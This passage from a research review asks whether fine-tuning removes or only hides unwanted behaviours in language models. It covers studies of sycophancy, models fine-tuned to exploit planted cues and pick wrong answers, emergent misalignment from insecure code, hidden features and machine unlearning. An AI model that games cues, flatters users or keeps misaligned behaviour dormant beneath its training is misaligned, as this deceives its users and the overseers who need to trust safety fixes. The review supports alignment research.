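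The protection was narrow. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. Askin and colleagues found broad repairs, but in models that were no longer training on the harmful data. In the experiments by Azarbal and colleagues, the task data kept training the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and the good examples countered this only in the contexts they covered.

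### Less agreement without more correction

A trait can also decline because another fault has replaced it. The original *Inoculation Prompting* paper used a version of the same mathematics data and measured sycophancy by how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer. Most prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this rate, but a model can stop confirming wrong answers without giving the right ones.

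*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examined what the model did instead of agreeing, using a rebuilt benchmark designed to prevent shortcuts. The study tested 16 inoculation prompts in two positions each, with four training runs per combination. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3. But in every condition, the model both rejected the false answer and gave the right one less than 0.6% of the time.

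Instead, the model refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing to one, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. These substitutes appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points. Even if absorption is the right explanation, this is a problem for using it as a defence, because a prompt that reduces the pressure to learn agreement doesn't teach the model to check a calculation. How strongly a prompt elicited sycophancy before training also only weakly predicted how well it worked, though the two should be closely related if absorption is the explanation.

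A drop in a trait score is therefore most informative alongside a measure of the behaviour that should replace the trait. For hallucination, that behaviour would be correct answers and honest admissions of ignorance. For toxicity, it might be a sensible continuation of the same sentence.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

The side effects might come from poorly chosen vectors, in which case better ones would avoid them. Ponkshe and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that safety may have no linear subspace of its own. It rests partly on their finding that harmful training moves the weights along the main directions of alignment training no more than mathematics training does. They obtained these directions with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for. If the columns of U are the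 top k directions, the share of a later weight update Δ that lies along them is

share = |UUᵀΔ|² / |Δ|²

Random directions captured about the same share. The alignment directions did have stronger effects, but on both kinds of behaviour. For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers kept only the part of each update that lay along the top 25% of directions:

| Directions kept | Mathematics accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness (1 to 5) after harmful training |
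|---|---|---|
| Top alignment directions | 21% | 3.29 |
| Randomly chosen alignment directions | 16% | 3.11 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 17% | 3.05 |

They infer that these are directions in which any change has a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

They then looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing the main directions of different updates. Let the columns of Q and R be perpendicular directions of length one, with k directions in Q and m in R. The overlap is

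overlap = |QᵀR|² / min(k, m)

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 when one contains the other and 0 when they are at right angles. Alignment training and harmful training never had the highest overlap of any pair, as they should have if safety had its own subspace, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. By the same measure, harmful prompts showed no subspace of their own in the activations either.

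The overlap ignores sign, so it doesn't distinguish movement towards safety from movement away from it. The subspaces can also contain hundreds of directions, while a persona vector is just one, and a shared subspace may still contain a direction that separates two behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works, but think it shows only that a given model has directions at particular layers that strongly affect safety, not that those directions are exclusive to safety or stay the same after fine-tuning. On this view, an "evil" direction affects how evil a particular model is, and may affect other behaviours too.

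### Selective action on a shared direction

When the directions for two behaviours overlap, whether an intervention on one looks selective depends on the intervention's size. Suppose the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Moving the activations 2 units along the first also moves them 0.6 units along the second, which may be too little to notice. Moving them 6 units along the first moves them 1.8 units along the second, almost as far as the smaller intervention moved them along the first.

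The steering experiments by Grant and colleagues fit this pattern. The "evil" vector reduced sycophancy at a strength of 5, but the sycophancy vector, which has a similar length, reduced it slightly more at a strength of 1.5. At a high enough strength, the "evil" vector therefore affected both traits. The study's calibration with capital letters likewise showed some selectivity at low strength and almost none at high strength.

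Developers can therefore use a direction selectively even if it isn't exclusive to one trait. In another example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised selected features, which greatly reduced broad misalignment and left most of the narrow habit in place. But researchers would have to test each new vector or subspace separately, by varying the strength of the intervention, doing the same with random directions and with shorter training, and comparing the unwanted trait at equal levels of wanted learning.

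The alignment directions that Ponkshe and colleagues found in the weights fail a test of this kind. When the researchers removed those directions from an update that mixed mathematics with harmful answers, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster. The hallucination vector in the November audit hasn't yet been tested this way, so it's unclear how much of the gain in refusals came from that direction.

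## Is the behaviour removed or only hidden? Tests by further training

Even a highly selective intervention may hide a behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they train the model further and measure how quickly the behaviour returns. A model that has kept most of what the behaviour requires should recover it faster than a similar model could learn it for the first time.

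### Choosing the comparison

One simple way to express the comparison is

saving = 1 − (steps to relearn the behaviour) / (steps to learn it for the first time)

A saving of 0 means the model has no head start, and a saving close to 1 means the behaviour was almost intact. In the letter-counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, the model that had learned a shortcut had a saving of about one third.

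The speed at which a suppressed behaviour returns should be compared with the speed at which a similar model that never had the behaviour learns it. Without this comparison, a fast return is weak evidence that the behaviour was only hidden, because some behaviours are quick to learn. For example, training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can misalign a model that has never been misaligned before. The retraining data also matter, because examples of the behaviour can teach it from scratch. If the behaviour returns after training on something unrelated, it is harder to explain as new learning.

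A behaviour can also be slow to return when it was only hidden. Suppose that a behaviour appears once a score reaches 0, and that each training step adds 1 to the score. A model that has never had the behaviour starts at −1 but first needs five steps to build the necessary features, so it takes six steps in all. A suppressed model still has all the features, but fine-tuning has pushed its score down to −10, so it takes ten steps. Its saving is therefore negative, at minus four steps, even though fine-tuning removed none of the features.

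### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, kept fine-tuning small models long after a behaviour had vanished from their output. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the models had learned. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree, in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, so that four levels of expansion turn one symbol into a string of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. A transformer with 12.6 million parameters first learned the whole grammar. The fine-tuning data then used only three of the six expansions for each symbol, with no explicit penalty on the others.

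At first, half the expansions in the model's output came from the deleted set. That share soon fell almost to zero, first at the bottom level of the tree and last at the top. But the model could still interpret the deleted expansions. When Luo and colleagues replaced part of the context with a deleted synonym, the internal state the model uses to predict the next token hardly changed, and its predictions stayed accurate. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

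The two processes also depended differently on the learning rate η. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all point the same way, the weight has moved by ηt after t steps. If their signs vary at random, it has moved by only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

Steady push: t = D/η

Random steps: t = D²/η²

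Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a change take three times as long if the updates push steadily towards it, and nine times as long if it results from random drift. The suppression of the output matched the prediction for a steady push, while the loss of the internal representations matched the one for random drift. Luo and colleagues conclude that the representations are gradually worn away by noise in the updates, and that training doesn't act against them.

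In another test, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights strongly enough towards their original values preserved the representations, while strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made them disappear sooner. If noise is the cause, long fine-tuning should erode any ability that the data don't exercise, including useful ones.

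To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and retrained each on the full grammar. At each level of the tree, they counted the steps until deleted expansions made up 45% of the output. Relearning took longer from later checkpoints. Checkpoints from before the representations decayed relearned the top three levels faster than a randomly initialised network learned them, with the greatest advantage at the top level. The last checkpoint relearned only the top level faster than the random network did.

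Relearning began to take longer while the representations were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less likely. The bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, as in the suppressed score example. These times come from a single run.

A randomly initialised network has to learn the entire grammar, so comparing a fine-tuned model with it can exaggerate how much training the fine-tuned model saves. In an experiment with natural language, Luo and colleagues used a better baseline, a model that had only ever seen English. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 steps. When they retrained the model on both languages from step 100 of fine-tuning, it recovered its French almost at once. When they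 started from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training as the English-only model.

The English-only model still learned French faster than a random network, because the languages share structure. If the random network had been the only comparison, the fine-tuned model would have seemed to retain its French long after most of its advantage came from its English training. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen code models to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated in only some cases.

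A single training run can therefore hide a behaviour early and erase it much later. Most of the evidence for bypass comes from models fine-tuned for a relatively short time, and may not apply to much longer training.

### A feature hidden behind one bias

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough for them to trace every feature. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16. Its output for a feature called B is

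output = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score computed from the four numbers and b is a bias, a constant that training can adjust. In the main experiment, B shares an axis with another feature, A, which points the opposite way. The researchers kept the compression step fixed throughout. Once the rest of the network had learned to reconstruct the inputs, they penalised B's output until it was almost always zero.

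The network can still distinguish B after suppression. Suppose, for example, that the score s is 0.5 when only B is present and −0.5 when only A is present. With a bias of 0, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. If suppression lowers the bias to −0.6, both outputs become 0, but the scores still differ, so restoring the old bias makes the outputs differ again.

Across 100 such networks, restoring that one bias raised the detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815. This measure is the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than an input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a separate group of 30 networks, detection was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the researchers restored the bias. Recovery was also incomplete by another measure, as the 100 networks detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

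Other interventions and networks gave different results. Replacing max(0, s + b) with the absolute value of s + b also increases the output, but the increase is largest for inputs with A alone. In the example, B alone gives 0.1 and A alone gives 1.1. Detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. Researchers who reactivate a suppressed behaviour therefore need to check that it returns in the right cases, because a rise in its overall frequency could be an artefact.

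In a network with an extra trainable layer, detection of B reached only 0.538 after the bias was restored, compared with 0.787 before suppression, because the extra layer had changed the signal that reached the output. In networks that used the smooth activation function GELU, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller but left detection at 0.851. Restoring the bias made the output larger but didn't improve detection, because B could still be detected from the small outputs.

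The biggest change came when the researchers also let training alter the compression step during suppression. The vector that encoded B shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training on the other 15 outputs caused most of this shrinkage. B interferes with the features that share its space, so training only those outputs shrank the vector just as much, as long as B still appeared in the inputs. When the researchers set B to zero in the inputs, the vector kept its full length. This may help explain why the representations lasted so long in the grammar experiment, where the deleted expansions no longer appeared in the training data and so could not interfere with other features.

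Even the shrunken vector carried some information about B. A linear probe could barely detect it, but a more flexible classifier scored about 0.72 until the researchers added a little noise. Samanta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to language models. They knew which feature to look for and had a saved copy of the old bias.

### Retraining suppressed models to misbehave

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* applies relearning tests to full-sized language models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four in five of the questions began with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as fake grading code or a professor's supposed opinion. For these questions, the training answers mentioned the cue partway through their reasoning and ended by choosing that wrong option.

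The study's exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted option when a cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B.

The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 new questions that contained cues. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on honest reasoning and correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled four answers to each question and rewarded correct answers over planted ones. The study's own method, PEARL, added attempts that began partway through a saved cheating response, and so also rewarded the model for recovering. Prefix-SFT used similar starting points but trained the model on a fixed correction. A fifth method, gradient ascent, raised the loss on examples of cheating. After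 gradient ascent, GPT-OSS-20B still had an exploit rate of 44.7%, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with cues fell to 0.7%.

The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B after suppression and after further training.

| Suppression method | No further training | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
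| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The results for renewed cheating don't show how fast the original model would have learned to cheat from the same examples, which is the most important comparison. The original model already followed cues 26.1% of the time, and the PEARL model cheated less than that even after 2,000 cheating examples. The rise to about 35% with the other methods could be a return of the old behaviour, new learning or both.

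Training on the reasoning examples roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods tested. These examples had nothing to do with cues, so new learning is a less likely explanation here. But the rates stayed well below the original model's, so the training may have restored some of the model's ordinary susceptibility to cues rather than the trained habit.

The results differed in the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after training on 2,000 cheating examples. GRPO alone failed to suppress the cheating, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8%, but training on the reasoning examples then cut it to 5.2%. Harmless training can therefore strengthen or weaken the same behaviour, depending on the state of the model.

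For emergent misalignment, the study does include a model that never had the behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. This behaviour has no single cue to target, so they suppressed it by training on 500 safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, or by rewarding aligned answers to the same prompts. They also tried an earlier remedy, training on secure code. They then trained each repaired model on insecure code again, and trained the original model on it for comparison. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

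| Starting model | No new insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Repaired with supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

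(GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning here.)

When trained on insecure code, all four repaired models became misaligned more slowly than the original. The repair probably also gave them a resistance that the original lacked, for example by strengthening the habit of answering as a careful assistant, so the slower relearning does not show that the trait was completely removed. A fairer baseline would be the original model after the same safety training. If that model became misaligned even more slowly than the repaired ones, some of the old misalignment probably survived the repair.

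PEARL's durability suggests that weaker methods leave in place a tendency to continue a bad response once it has begun. The study builds on earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and PEARL trains the model to recover from a bad start. When GRPO made the same number of attempts per prompt, 1.50% of answers were misaligned after 18,000 insecure examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL, so extra attempts alone don't explain PEARL's advantage. GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards in PEARL's training and also scored the final test, but three other judges gave PEARL the lowest misalignment rate too.

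Ordinary reasoning examples did not bring emergent misalignment back. After supervised repair, they lowered it from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Knowledge that models should have forgotten

The same question arises for machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular facts or texts from a trained model, ideally leaving it as if it had never been trained on them. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used activation patching and restored selected weights to see what fine-tuning for this purpose changes. It found that the fine-tuning alters how a model retrieves the knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Most of the apparent forgetting came from changed activations in the final layer's MLP. This resembles the bypass account of toxicity, although in GPT-2 the main changes occurred in earlier layers.

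Later studies relied more on retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained each model on no more data than it had been trained to forget. One unlearning method lowered the accuracy of Yi-6B, an open model, on the data to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. A single pass of retraining on those data restored it to about 77%. The retraining data contained the answers, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model still had them. Retraining on other data also improved performance, though more slowly, and new learning is a weaker explanation for that improvement.

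Repeated unlearning sometimes damaged all of a model's abilities. In some of these cases, retraining restored the model almost completely, although prompts, worked examples and compressing the weights did not bring the knowledge back. In others, retraining did not work either. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which a model seemed to have permanently lost the target data without wider damage.

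How much knowledge returns after retraining can depend on which part of the model the researchers edited. Most erasure methods change the MLP layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also edited the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Their method finds directions shared by words related to a subject, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand" for Harry Potter, and subtracts those directions from the words' embeddings. They tested it on 18 subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. They then retrained the models on a few paragraphs about each subject. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.4% before erasure.

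| Erasure method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with embedding edits | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with embedding edits | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with embedding edits | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU pushes the model's activations on the subject towards random vectors, CRISP suppresses sparse-autoencoder features, and SNMF removes directions from the MLP weights. With RMU, the embedding edits made almost no difference right after erasure but a 23-point difference after retraining. This is good evidence that knowledge left in the embeddings helped the model relearn.

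The direction of the embedding edits mattered for erasure. Used alone, the edits lowered accuracy to 45.8%, while random noise scaled to the same size and added to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%. But it is hard to tell how much of the remaining recovery is new learning without a comparison model that has never read about these subjects.

Researchers can also use probes to look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear classifier as a probe to distinguish passages a model had memorised from paraphrases it had not, and tested it on unseen passages. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, four unlearning methods greatly changed what the model wrote but left the internal signal used by the probe in place.

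A surviving signal doesn't prove that the ability survives, though. When Rupa and Andy removed the classifier's direction from one layer, most of the signal at that layer disappeared, but the model could still recite the text. A randomly initialised copy, which had memorised nothing, showed more than half of the pretrained model's average signal (0.188 compared with 0.323). A classifier can also have low accuracy when the information is still there. If training reverses the meaning of a direction, the classifier might get 95% of its answers wrong, and reversing them would make it 95% accurate.

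### Comparison with a model retrained without the data

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. They then repeated the training with only the facts to keep. This gave them a reference that most unlearning studies lack, a model that had never learned the other facts.

One study compared two families of unlearning methods. Suppression methods lower the probability of the facts to be forgotten. Restoration methods try to undo the learning, either by returning the model's predictions on those facts to what they were before, or by subtracting the weight change that learning the facts produces. At matched levels of forgetting, restoration left models closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of roughly 2 to 4, compared with 5 to 7 for suppression. Suppression made the facts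 less likely than they were for a model that had never learned them, so it changed the model in a new way instead of returning it to its earlier state. On TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, the divergences were about 0.1 for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression.

However, Yang and Yeung measured this closeness on wordings that had appeared in training. When they rephrased the facts, models that had passed the test still had a loss 2.82 nats lower than models that had never learned the facts, which means they gave the rephrased facts about 17 times the probability. Repeating the reference training changed the results for most facts by less than 1 nat, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. Methods that restored predictions often hid the knowledge only on familiar questions. Subtracting the weight change generalised better to new wordings but damaged the model's knowledge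 of facts it was supposed to keep.

Yang and Yeung also created an example of pure suppression by taking a model that could state the facts and subtracting 10 from the final scores of the tokens in the answers it was meant to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based on its outputs, although none of its knowledge had been removed. They note that retraining would reveal the suppression, because such a model relearns the answers instantly.

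### Telling the mechanisms apart

Bypass, directional suppression and conditionalisation all leave some of the behaviour in the model, so it could return under any of them. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how fast the behaviour returns, what triggers its return and where the model changes.

Conditionalisation is the easiest to check, because the old prompt or a similar one should bring the behaviour back without further training, as it did in many inoculated models. Luo and colleagues ran a comparable test on their grammar model. They gave it the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted expansions, and it almost always used the permitted expansions in the half it wrote. Suppression in that model therefore didn't depend on the absence of a cue from the old data.

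If fine-tuning hides a behaviour behind a different response, such as refusal, training that weakens this response should bring the behaviour back, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers could test this by training a model to answer safe requests that it had wrongly refused, then checking whether it also answers dangerous ones. If it does, that would support this account, since it would be hard to explain the dangerous answers as something the model learned from the safe data.

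Bypass and directional suppression are harder to tell apart, because both predict that the behaviour will return quickly and both can involve the same shift in activations. One test would be to retrain a suppressed model while holding its activations fixed along the direction of that shift. If the behaviour returned as fast as in ordinary retraining, and holding a random direction fixed also made no difference, its return would not require movement along the direction of the shift. If it returned much more slowly, that would support the directional account.

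Researchers could also copy activations from the retrained model into the suppressed one, a few components at a time. If the original bypass account of toxicity is right, restoring the activity of the old toxic neurons should bring back most of the behaviour. The broader directional account would fit better if bringing it back took small shifts in thousands of other neurons.
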